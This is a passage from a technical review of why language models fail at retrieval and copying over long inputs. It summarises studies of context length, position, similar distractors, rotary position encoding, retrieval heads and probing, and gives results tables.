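A failed lookup could mean that the model lost track of the key, or that it had the key and still wrote the wrong value. To tell these apart, Whitecross and Rahimi took, for each model and length, 200 cases in which the model had solved the maths problem. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, marked where the tested model began its lookup in each output. The researchers cut the output there and added a short text that restated the right key and ended with the exact characters that precede the value in the table. The tested model then had only to write the value.

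On the shorter inputs, Llama completed the entry correctly 40.7 percent of the time, about half its score when the prompt stated the key from the start. On the longer inputs, it scored 7.9 percent. For Qwen3-8B with thinking enabled, the injection did not help on the shorter inputs: it scored 52.5 percent with the injected text and 53.4 percent without it.

The paper gives one example, from Qwen3-8B with thinking and an input of about 4,000 tokens. The solution to the maths problem is 2880, and the table's value for that key begins with "oWI". The model solves the problem, writes out more than 250 keys, and then gives the wrong value, "aNdVypRo8F". In the injected run, the researchers cut the output after the maths and supplied the start of the row, "2880,". The model continued with the same wrong value.

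Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the main fault is in copying, since the model already has the right key. The test rules out a wrong or misformatted key, but it does not fully separate finding from copying, because the key doesn't give the row's location. The model still has to attend to the right row among more than 200 that look almost the same. If it attends to the wrong one, it can copy that row perfectly and still fail.

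The printed example may be a case of this. A model making up characters at random would be very unlikely to produce the same ten twice, so the string may have come from another row. The paper prints only part of the table, so readers can't check this. The accuracy score counts a value from the wrong row and an invented value as the same error.

The comparison with 27.1 percent is also slightly uneven, because the original score includes maths errors and the injected cases don't. The random strings limit how far the result applies to documents. In ordinary prose, the words already copied help a model predict the next one, which makes copying easier but also makes a plausible wrong word more likely. All the models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about larger ones.

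The result matters most for multi-hop questions. A model that lists passages before it reasons is in much the same position as one that is given the key. But in a bridge question, such as the one about Radiohead, the model has to reason before it can find some of the passages. In response, Whitecross and Rahimi built RecaLLM, a system that lets a model pause its reasoning at any point to copy from the input.

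### Longer inputs without harder retrieval

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long input still lowers accuracy when the model can retrieve everything it needs.

The researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, and inserted filler between them. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the input, where models find it most easily. The four tasks were adding three variables from a list of fifty, school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and short programming exercises (HumanEval). In one run the model had to solve the problem. In a separate run it had to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and a single wrong character counted as a failure.

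With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same share as with no filler. Its accuracy on those problems still fell from 63.2 to 39.0 percent. The 30 problems it could not recite can account for at most 3 points of that 24.2-point drop, so at least 21 points came from problems it could recite in full.

The essays could still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Next they moved the blank space in front of the evidence, which put the evidence right beside the question. In the last test they put the filler back between the evidence and the question and masked it, blocking attention to it. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, and the only difference was the distance between the evidence and the question.

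| Llama-3.1-8B with 30,000 tokens of filler | Adding variables | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no filler (%) | 96.0 | 87.8 | 63.2 | 57.3 |
| Change with essays (points) | −85.0 | −12.3 | −24.2 | −47.6 |
| Change with blank space in between | −48.0 | −7.0 | −20.2 | −31.7 |
| Change with blank space before the evidence | −20.0 | −7.1 | −19.4 | −18.3 |
| Change with masked filler | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
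| Exact recitation with essays (%) | 83.0 | 89.0 | 97.0 | 89.2 |

Changes are measured from the no-filler score in each test, which varied by up to about two points. Mistral-7B, the other open model, showed the same pattern with mostly smaller losses. Its accuracy on the programming exercises fell from 34.8 percent to zero with the essays, while its exact recitation rose from 81.5 to 91.0 percent.

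In one printed example of such a failure, the problem gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model restates every condition correctly, including that x2 equals 100, and then writes that it does not have the value of x2. Because the restated facts are complete, the error comes from the reasoning factor p(y | z, q, c), and no count of missing or invented passages would include it.

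Llama lost more accuracy with masked filler than with blank space on all four tasks. This is the most surprising result, because if the filler did harm by drawing attention away from the evidence, masking it should have helped more than blank space did. It is also the hardest to interpret. Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier work on positions that are rare in training, but masking may also disrupt the model by leaving a gap in the input unlike anything it was trained on.

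### What this means for a recall step that succeeds

Of these tests, the one with blank space before the evidence is most like a recall step that leaves the document in view. Llama's accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points in that test, so a perfect list would probably not restore it to the level of a short input. Moving the evidence beside the question reduced the loss from 48 to 20 points for adding variables and from 32 to 18 for programming, but made almost no difference on the other two tasks.

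This is only an approximation, because the evidence in the test was part of the input rather than something the model had just written. The recitation scores also come from separate runs, so they show that Llama could copy the evidence when told to, but not that it used the right text when it answered directly. If length is the problem, the obvious response is to give the recited text back to the model without the document, and Du and colleagues propose a two-pass prompt that does this.

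The larger models of the time were much less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly, but lost 7 points on GSM8K, 1 on MMLU and 3 on HumanEval. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. Only Claude had a very large loss, falling from 82.2 to 14.6 percent on MMLU. Guessing among four options should score about 25 percent, so many of Claude's outputs may have broken the required format. Claude's printed results for adding variables and for HumanEval are identical in every column, so one of the two rows is probably a misprint.

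Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for the closed models, which sometimes refused to recite from a long input. Their evidence that accuracy falls even when retrieval is perfect therefore comes from two small open models.

### The end of the input and the middle

Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at either end, an effect now known as "lost in the middle". Later tests suggest that the effect depends strongly on what surrounds the information. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) varied the answer's position in inputs of a fixed length, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found the effect weaker on easier tasks.

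Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied position, filler and length together. They placed a GSM8K problem at the end or in the middle of the input. The filler was other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or text from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition.

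| Accuracy at 64K (%), end → middle | Worked solutions as filler | Unanswered problems as filler |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 |
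| Kimi K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 |

The last four rows show newer models from the same companies. When worked solutions surrounded the problem, three of the four scored within a few points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. All four still lost 18 to 54 points when the surrounding text was unanswered problems.

Length made the effect worse for some models. With worked solutions as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8K, 24 at 32K and 88 at 64K. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost no points at any of these lengths.

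With Wikipedia and news text as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 98 percent when the target was at the end of a 64K input and 100 percent when it was in the middle. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each scored 2 points lower in the middle than at the end. Only the two weakest models in the first group had larger drops, 32 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 14 for GLM-4.7-FlashX. So for most of these models, putting the target in the middle lowered scores substantially only when the surrounding text resembled it.

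The wrong answers also suggest that the models had solved, or simply repeated, the wrong problem. Across the first five models, 76 percent of the errors in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22 percent at the end, where most matches were probably chance overlaps between small whole numbers. At 8K with worked solutions, every wrong answer Qwen gave in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem.

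In a recall step, this would be a wrong passage. But Zhang, Huang and colleagues moved the whole task, including the question, whereas a recall prompt normally leaves the question at the end and has only the evidence in the middle. When a question is surrounded by other unanswered problems, it may be unclear which one to answer, and that can't happen when the question comes last. When the researchers put a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8K input, all nine models returned to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. They acknowledge that they may have measured interference from similar questions rather than an effect of position. With 50 problems per condition, differences of less than about 14 points are also uncertain.

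### Passages that resemble the right one

If similar text causes so much of the error, a model should lose accuracy when the distractors become more similar but length and position stay the same. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested this in *The First Drop of Ink* with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Each input contained one passage with the answer, shuffled among distractors of 100 to 150 tokens. The easy distractors repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, and the random ones came from anywhere in Wikipedia. The hard ones came from a search engine's results for the question, after the researchers removed any passages that contained the answer. The questions came from HotpotQA and three other datasets.

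Accuracy fell as the share of hard distractors grew, and much of the drop came with the first small increase. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, raising the share from zero to 10 percent caused 58 percent of the accuracy loss seen between zero and 100 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected if every added distractor did equal harm. Most combinations of model and dataset showed a similar pattern, including those with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. At 128,000 tokens, though, 10 percent is about a hundred passages on the subject of the question. Most real case files would be past that point before anyone added irrelevant material.

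Gao and colleagues also used this setup to separate the effect of similarity from that of length. They started with two inputs of 131,000 tokens and shortened both to 27,000, removing only hard distractors from the first and only random ones from the second. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both until about 47,000 tokens remained. The second input kept about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors, so its improvement came purely from removing irrelevant text. The results differed only at the end, when the input with almost no hard distractors gave clearly better results than the one that consisted almost entirely of them.

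Length and similarity therefore both matter, at least for the two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in this test. Filtering out most near-duplicates from a document may therefore help a recall step mainly by making the document shorter.

Similar distractors should mostly lead models to pick the wrong passage, as when Command-R picked the article on the Siri Remote. But Gao and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they did not observe which passage a model had relied on.

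Other studies find smaller effects in stronger models:

- *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) held the length and the number of records fixed for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B. Unrelated distractors and ones from the same field did almost no harm. Distractors in the same format as the target lowered Claude's accuracy by 11 points, to 88.9 percent, the only statistically significant drop in the study. GPT-4.1 still scored 96.7 percent.
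- *MUDDLE* (2026) compared on-topic documents with random ones of the same length. For GPT-5-mini, the random documents made little difference, and the on-topic ones cost a little more, mainly in the larger inputs.
- *UNREAL* (2026) found that distractors chosen by a search system lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap widened as the number grew.

In the first of these studies, distractors that were near aliases of the target hurt the two larger models less than distractors that only shared its format. The harm evidently depends on what a distractor has in common with the target as well as on how closely the two resemble each other.

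### Questions that share few words with the answer

In passkey tests, the question repeats a word from the hidden sentence. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this cue by using questions that share almost no words with the sentence that answers them. In one example, the hidden sentence is about a character named Stuart who has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. To find the sentence, the model has to use the fact that brandade contains fish and connect it with being vegan.

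Accuracy fell much faster with length than in ordinary passkey tests. GPT-4o, one of the best of the 13 models, scored 99.3 percent on short inputs and 69.7 percent at 32,000 tokens. The filler was book text, and GPT-4o could answer the same question when the input was short, so it was failing to find the relevant sentence in the longer text. In a recall step, this failure would appear as an omission. The second fact in a multi-hop question can be hard to find for the same reason.

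Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended the test to show what a model misses. They numbered the lines of inputs up to a million characters long and told each model to answer the question and cite every line it based its answer on. This tests which lines a model chooses, not how well it copies them. In one version, a second hidden sentence states the general fact that links the question to the character, such as what a dish contains.

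| Correctly cited (%) | Fact about the character | General fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| o3-mini | 54.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 29.4 |

GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 left out the general fact about four times in five. They may not have needed it, since a model that has learned in training what brandade contains can answer from the other sentence alone. But training cannot supply the fact that this Stuart is vegan, so a model that does not cite that line has either missed it or failed to report where its answer came from. Sonnet 4.5 left out that line in about a third of cases and o3-mini in almost half.

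Banerjee and colleagues then changed the general fact so that it contradicted real-world knowledge, which makes a model that relies on its training likely to answer incorrectly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Sonnet models gave far fewer answers that were both correct and properly cited. For GLM-5.2, the share of such answers barely fell, from 73 to 70 percent. The low citation rates of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 therefore seem to come at least partly from using trained knowledge instead of the input.

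### Which effects remain in frontier models

Banerjee and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that length alone matters less for newer models. They hid two facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts and asked questions that required combining the two. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98 percent of these questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, or very roughly 200,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93 and 100 percent up to 700,000 characters. In 2024, Command-R-Plus failed a similar task with two passkeys on long inputs.

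The same three models did less well on real news articles. Banerjee and colleagues gave them 50 questions that each needed two to four facts. The inputs were about 240,000 characters long and contained all the necessary articles, with 20 others mixed in. GPT-5 answered 86 percent of the questions correctly, Sonnet 4.5 82 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 78 percent. These questions are harder in several ways, so we can't attribute the gap to similar distractors alone.

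Similar distractors have lowered accuracy in several large recent models, including MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6, though the size of the drop varies widely. Low word overlap no longer makes GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash fail, but it still causes omissions in other models. The evidence for the fall in accuracy after reasoning and for the losses with masked filler is much narrower, because it comes from open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the masking test on closed models, because it requires control over the attention calculation, but they could repeat the lookup task on any model with just a prompt and a table of random strings.

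## What theory and internal measurements say about copying errors

The tests described so far measure how a model's output changes with its input. Researchers can also record where an open model's attention goes while it copies, or prove mathematically what a simplified model can and cannot copy. Most of this work uses small models, so any tests on frontier models are especially valuable as evidence.

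### How a transformer copies a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and each layer adds something to it. An attention head turns the hidden state of the current token into a query, and the hidden state of each token it can attend to into a key and a value. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, which is high when the two match well. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

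a_j = e^(s_j) / Σ_i e^(s_i)

Here s_j is the score of token j, a_j is its weight, and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. The weights are positive and add up to one. The head takes the average of the values, weighted by a_j, and adds the result to the current hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

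An attention head copies when it puts most of its weight on one earlier token and makes the model more likely to write that token next.

### How other text dilutes attention

The weights add up to one, so every token in the input takes some weight from the others. Suppose the target token scores 8, every unrelated token scores 0, and a token in a near-copy of the target passage scores 7. Suppose also that these scores stay fixed as the input changes.

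| Other text in the input | Weight on the target (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated tokens | 75 |
| 10,000 unrelated tokens | 23 |
| 100,000 unrelated tokens | 3 |
| 1,000 unrelated tokens and 1 near-copy | 59 |
| 1,000 unrelated tokens and 10 near-copies | 20 |

The target has the highest score in every row, but in the third row 97 percent of what the head passes on comes from other tokens. One near-copy takes as much weight as about 1,100 unrelated tokens, because e^7 is about 1,100. If the unrelated text grew a hundredfold, the target's score would have to rise by 4.6 points to keep its weight at 75 percent. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes SSMax, a modified softmax that multiplies all scores by a constant times log N, where N is the number of tokens, so that the gap between the target's score and the others grows with the input.

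*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* distinguishes two ways attention can fail, both included in the table. A single distractor can score higher than the evidence, which should lead to a clean copy of the wrong passage. Or many weaker distractors can together outweigh the evidence, which leaves the attention head with a blend of many tokens and little information about any one of them.

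Gao and colleagues measured the scores in their experiment with easy and hard distractors and found that, in an input of 128,000 tokens, each hard-distractor token added about 340 times as much to the softmax sum as an easy-distractor token. At that ratio, hard distractors making up 1 percent of the text would take about three quarters of the weight given to all distractors. The ratio fell to about 60 when 90 percent of the distractors were hard, which fits their finding that the first few hard distractors do the most damage.

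Dilution does not explain everything Gao and colleagues saw. Dividing all the scores by 0.9 sharpens the softmax and should move weight back to the target, but when they did this to Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy fell.

### Does the weight on the evidence predict errors?

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) measured attention and accuracy in the same trials, using five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the river's code. The rest of the input was either neutral filler, such as random words, or more sentences of the same form about 51 different nouns.

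With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 100 percent of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 11 to 21 percent when the filler was replaced with sentences of the same form. Over 126,473 trials on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the weight on the evidence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how far the probability of the right answer fell, depending on the model, while input length explained 2 to 8 percent.

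Much of this drop occurred because Liu drew the nouns at random, so some filler sentences gave the river a different code, and no reader could tell which code was right. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 25 to 52 percent when at least one filler sentence gave a conflicting code and 97 to 100 percent when none did, even though the input was full of sentences that differed only in the noun and the number. Without conflicting codes, the weight on the evidence explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflicting code, so the experiment does not show whether similar sentences about other nouns reduce accuracy at those lengths.

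Liu also did not change the attention weights directly, so the correlation does not show that a low weight causes the error. The correlation is consistent with the arithmetic of the softmax, however. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the weight on the evidence fell to about 0.35, and its losses rose steeply below that.

The same experiment helps explain why Du and colleagues' Llama model lost more accuracy when they masked the filler than when they replaced it with blank space. In Liu's lookup task, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. The gap itself, which masking leaves in the sequence of positions, therefore does harm. Liu's test does not overturn the wider finding that length can hurt reasoning, because 4,096 tokens of visible, mostly blank text lowered the same model's MMLU score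 from 59.1 percent without filler to 36.0 percent.

### Copying by matching and copying by position

Even when attention is sharp, a model needs a way to locate the next token to copy. It can match local context by finding an earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and copying the token that followed them. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. The model can also copy by position, tracking that it has written k tokens and fetching token k + 1 of the source.

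Matching works well as long as the last few tokens occur only once. Suppose clause 4 of a contract reads "the supplier shall give written notice within 14 days" and clause 9 reads the same except for "30 days". A model copying clause 9 finds two matches when it reaches "within", each with a different continuation. To choose the right one, it must determine which clause it is copying, either from text further back or from the position.

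In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings that make matching hard. In one task, the models had to repeat strings of 128 to about 4,000 tokens that contained only two different tokens. In the other, they had to turn 200 to 500 readings from simulated physics experiments into a Python list. Many of the readings came from regular waves, so the same numbers kept recurring. A copy with even one error counted as wrong.

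All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy dropped as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50 percent. To isolate the effect of repetition, Wen and colleagues built strings, all of length 1,000, by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then changing some tokens at random. Each model copied the string correctly less often when more of the blocks were left intact.

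In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) confirmed that these strings are hard because they repeat. They tested the same three models and Qwen3.5 on strings of up to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but failed on long runs of the same letter. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once produced 79,984 characters, and at other times it stopped early or returned nothing.

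The only difficulty in reproducing a run of identical letters, such as b's, is stopping at the right point. Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers can't do this when the run is long enough. After enough b's, the model's internal state no longer changes with each new one, just as a rounded total eventually stops changing when a computer keeps adding the same small number to it. A model that correctly writes the last b will therefore write another. The proof covers models in which position affects attention only through a penalty that levels off with distance. It doesn't cover the position encoding that most current models use, but small models with that encoding also failed when Guo and colleagues trained them on this task.

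### The argument from positional encoding

Most current models represent position with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. When a model repeats a string of n tokens, each copied token is about n places after its source. This distance varies with the string's length, so the model can't learn a single distance that always works. Wen and colleagues think that training therefore favors matching, which is easier.

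They support this with two theorems. No single-layer transformer with an encoding of this type can copy every string of up to five tokens drawn from a two-token vocabulary. A two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy all strings from such a vocabulary up to a length that depends on how large its parameters may be. Copying by position is therefore possible for RoPE models, and the difficulty is in training them to do it.

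Small models trained to copy only random strings made from two tokens copied other random strings perfectly but did poorly when one token was much more common, as one would expect if they matched local context. Wen and colleagues then retrained a two-layer model on such uneven strings and mapped its attention as it failed to copy a 100-token string. Some first-layer heads attended to the markers around the string, which a model needs to work out its position. Others attended a fixed distance back, a pattern the researchers associate with induction. The second-layer head attended to the right source token but also to wrong tokens near it at regular intervals.

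The map suggests a mixture of the two methods, but it covers only one tiny model and does not establish what GPT-5.5 does. Changing the encoding provides a stronger argument. Wen and colleagues built a version of RoPE that gives each token a row and a column, starting a new row at every line break, so that a source token and its copy share a column. A 1.4-billion-parameter model with this encoding, fine-tuned on copying, was nearly perfect on two-token strings of a type it had not seen in fine-tuning. The much larger Qwen3-8B still failed after the same fine-tuning.

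### From repetitive strings to ordinary prose

In ordinary prose, a run of five or six words is usually unique even in a long document, so matching those words should lead the model to the right passage. But contracts, statutes and case files reuse whole sentences with one number or name changed. In those documents, the theory predicts that the model will start copying one clause and switch partway to a near-duplicate. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested this.

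Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *When Copying Is Hard*. They asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from medical articles, Python snippets, and random strings resembling security keys. The table shows how often the output matched the target exactly.

| Identical outputs (%) | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 68 | 54 | 54 |
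| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 77 | 80 | 67 |
| Ministral-8B | 19 | 41 | 96 | 43 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model, reached 56 percent on the contracts. A model could score low there without miscopying the legal text, because it also had to choose the right clauses, start and stop in the right places, and put the text into a structured format. After fine-tuning on the task, the three small models scored 90 to 99 percent on contracts, so most of their earlier errors were probably about format and boundaries. Fine-tuning barely helped Qwen3-4B with the random keys, raising its score from 54 to 56 percent.

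Zhang, Gao and colleagues also measured how close the model was to copying correctly when it made an error. For each source token, they subtracted the strongest alternative's logit from the token's own. This margin was usually large in correct copies. When Qwen3-8B replaced a token in the middle of a passage, the correct token's logit was typically only slightly lower than the strongest alternative's. When it ran past the end of a passage, the next source token's logit was typically only slightly higher than the strongest alternative's. In one case, the model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" inside a long key but copied the surrounding characters correctly. In another, it had to quote a laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence, leaving out the one about control cells.

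A slip like the second would count as an omission in a recall step, even though the model had found the right place. These errors add up over long outputs. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), some models could copy 100 high-precision numbers into a program without error, but none could copy 300. Numbers rewritten in an equivalent format were counted as errors.

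### What rotary encoding does over long distances

RoPE may also interfere with finding the right passage in the first place. It splits the query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score between two tokens at distance m is then a sum of waves:

S(m) = Σ_n r_n · cos(m·ω_n + φ_n)

The sizes r_n and starting angles φ_n depend on the content of the two tokens, and ω_n is the speed at which pair n rotates. With typical settings, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 full turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

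Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, show that the fast and slow waves cause opposite problems. In an invented example, a relevant token at distance m scores 4.5 + 2·cos(m), and a distractor always scores 4. At distance 0 the relevant token scores higher, at 6.5. At distance 3 its score falls to about 2.5, below the distractor's, although neither token's content has changed. Wu, Du and Peng call this semantic reversal. Removing the fast wave prevents it, since the relevant token then always scores 4.5, but the score no longer distinguishes neighboring positions, such as distances 3 and 4. They call this positional insensitivity.

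As the context grows, a head needs a larger share of fast waves to keep neighboring positions apart, which raises the risk of reversals. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, there is a length beyond which a given comparison between two tokens cannot avoid both reversal and insensitivity. During recall, a reversal would send attention to the wrong passage, and insensitivity would make it harder to move along the right passage one token at a time.

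They then estimated both weaknesses from the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 49 long-context task settings. The estimates ranked reasoning tasks as more prone to reversal and tasks with many keys to look up as more prone to insensitivity. The rankings for the two models were similar on most tasks but differed sharply on those that ask for the item next to a given one, which are the closest to copying. Strengthening or weakening the fast waves in selected heads improved accuracy in about 64 percent of the settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These figures probably overstate the gains on new examples, because the best of several adjustments was chosen on the same examples used to measure accuracy.

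The theorem does not give a length at which a whole model must fail, because it concerns one score comparison in one head, and a model combines hundreds of heads over many layers. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash joined facts from inputs of a million characters with almost no errors, though the models' developers have not published how they encode position.

### Heads that retrieve

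*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a small share of attention heads does much of the copying. The researchers hid a sentence in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model a question that the sentence answered. They counted a head as copying a token if the head put its highest weight on that token in the hidden sentence and the model wrote the same token next. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies this way, so a head that copies 9 out of 10 tokens scores 0.9.

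A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score over about 600 tests was above 0.1. Only 3 to 6 percent of the heads in each of the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models of that period met this threshold. After chat training or training on longer inputs, mostly the same heads remained retrieval heads.

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested what these heads contribute by masking them, or switching off their output. Masking the top 50 brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50 percent, while masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. One hidden sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some of the heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, the answer recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

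Some errors also occurred without masking. When a model left out part of the sentence, the retrieval heads had missed that part. When it gave an irrelevant passage from the input, the heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When it invented an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which often receives attention when there is no better target. The Apple Remote example includes all three kinds of error.

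Later work shows that the heads involved change from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the same definition to each token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads were copying at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. They then masked the heads that were copying at each step and had the model write the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list. Masking 20 of the heads chosen this way cut accuracy from 100 percent to zero, even though other heads partly took over.

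The large effect is unsurprising, because the masked heads were by definition the ones attending to the right token at that moment. But the comparison does show that a fixed list omits many of the heads that matter. A model could therefore copy most of a passage but lose one phrase because the heads needed for that phrase were not active. Lin and colleagues also found that the hidden state at one token correlates strongly with which heads will copy one or two tokens later. They read this as internal planning, but the correlation could also arise because neighboring tokens have similar hidden states.

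Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, extended the masking to paragraph-long answers based on several documents. They used an automatic checker to measure how much of each answer the documents supported. Masking 100 retrieval heads lowered the supported share from 80.1 to 35.6 percent in Llama-2-7B, and from 86.4 to 51.5 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. Masking random heads had no significant effect.

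They also sorted the errors by hand. In ordinary unfaithful answers, 48 percent of the errors were incomplete information, 40 percent were fabrications and 12 percent were inconsistencies. With masked heads, the shares were 50, 36 and 14 percent. The similarity makes it plausible that weak retrieval causes many natural errors, though other faults could produce a similar mix. Masking shows that a model needs these heads to copy, but not that they caused any particular error made without masking.

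### Hidden states that contain the location

A model can encode where the evidence is and still answer wrongly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models either 100 pairs of random keys and values or a question with 30 documents, one of which held the answer. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict which pair or document the model needed. They then tested the probe on unseen inputs.

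For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the probe at the best layer almost always identified the right key-value pair, even when the model gave a wrong value. In the document task, the probe was also right more often than the model's answers, wherever the needed document was. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell". When the evidence was in the middle of the input, the probe could locate it only in later layers, and the later the layer, the less accurate the model's answers were.

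These results show that the hidden state contains information about the location, but not that the model uses it. The probe learned from the right answers as labels, so it can pick up a pattern that the rest of the network ignores. Testing whether the model uses the information would require changing that part of the hidden state, for example so that it indicates another document, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

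Even if the model uses the answer's location, such as document 17, it still has to retrieve the answer from there. The probe only has to choose one of 30 or 100 options, while the model has to write out a value or an answer, so some of the gap between them may come from copying or reading errors after the model has found the right place. Whitecross and Rahimi's injection test, in which models had the right key and still wrote the wrong value, points to the same stage.

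### How trained knowledge gets in

Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token's hidden state separately. Research suggests that these networks store much of what a model learned in training. The attention heads and the feed-forward network add to the same hidden state, so the next token can reflect the input, trained knowledge, or both.

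Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure the two contributions in Llama-2-7B, using answers that people had checked against the supplied documents. For each attention head, they compared the hidden state of every token the model wrote with the hidden states of the input tokens the head attended to most. High similarity suggests that the model was using what it had attended to. For each feed-forward network, they measured how much it changed the model's next-token predictions.

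In unfaithful answers, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had lower similarity scores than in faithful ones, and the feed-forward networks in the later layers changed the predictions more. The heads most closely linked to errors also tended to have parameters that favor copying. A further analysis suggested that these heads usually attended to the right text, but that the model lost the information while generating the answer.

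Both measures are indirect. An invented sentence resembles the source less than a faithful one does, whatever the cause, so a low similarity score may partly reflect the error itself rather than its cause. A feed-forward network can also change a prediction for reasons unrelated to stored facts, such as grammar. Sun and colleagues therefore also added noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward networks they suspected. Each change made faithful answers less likely than the same change to other parts of the model did. This shows that the balance between the copying heads and these networks affects faithfulness, but the evidence comes from one 2023 model. *InterpDetect* (2025) builds on the same two measures to detect unsupported answers.

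*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can switch between its input and its memory. Changing the internal computation of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters sometimes made them stop copying a false statement from the input and give the true answer from memory, or do the reverse. This worked less often in the smallest model.

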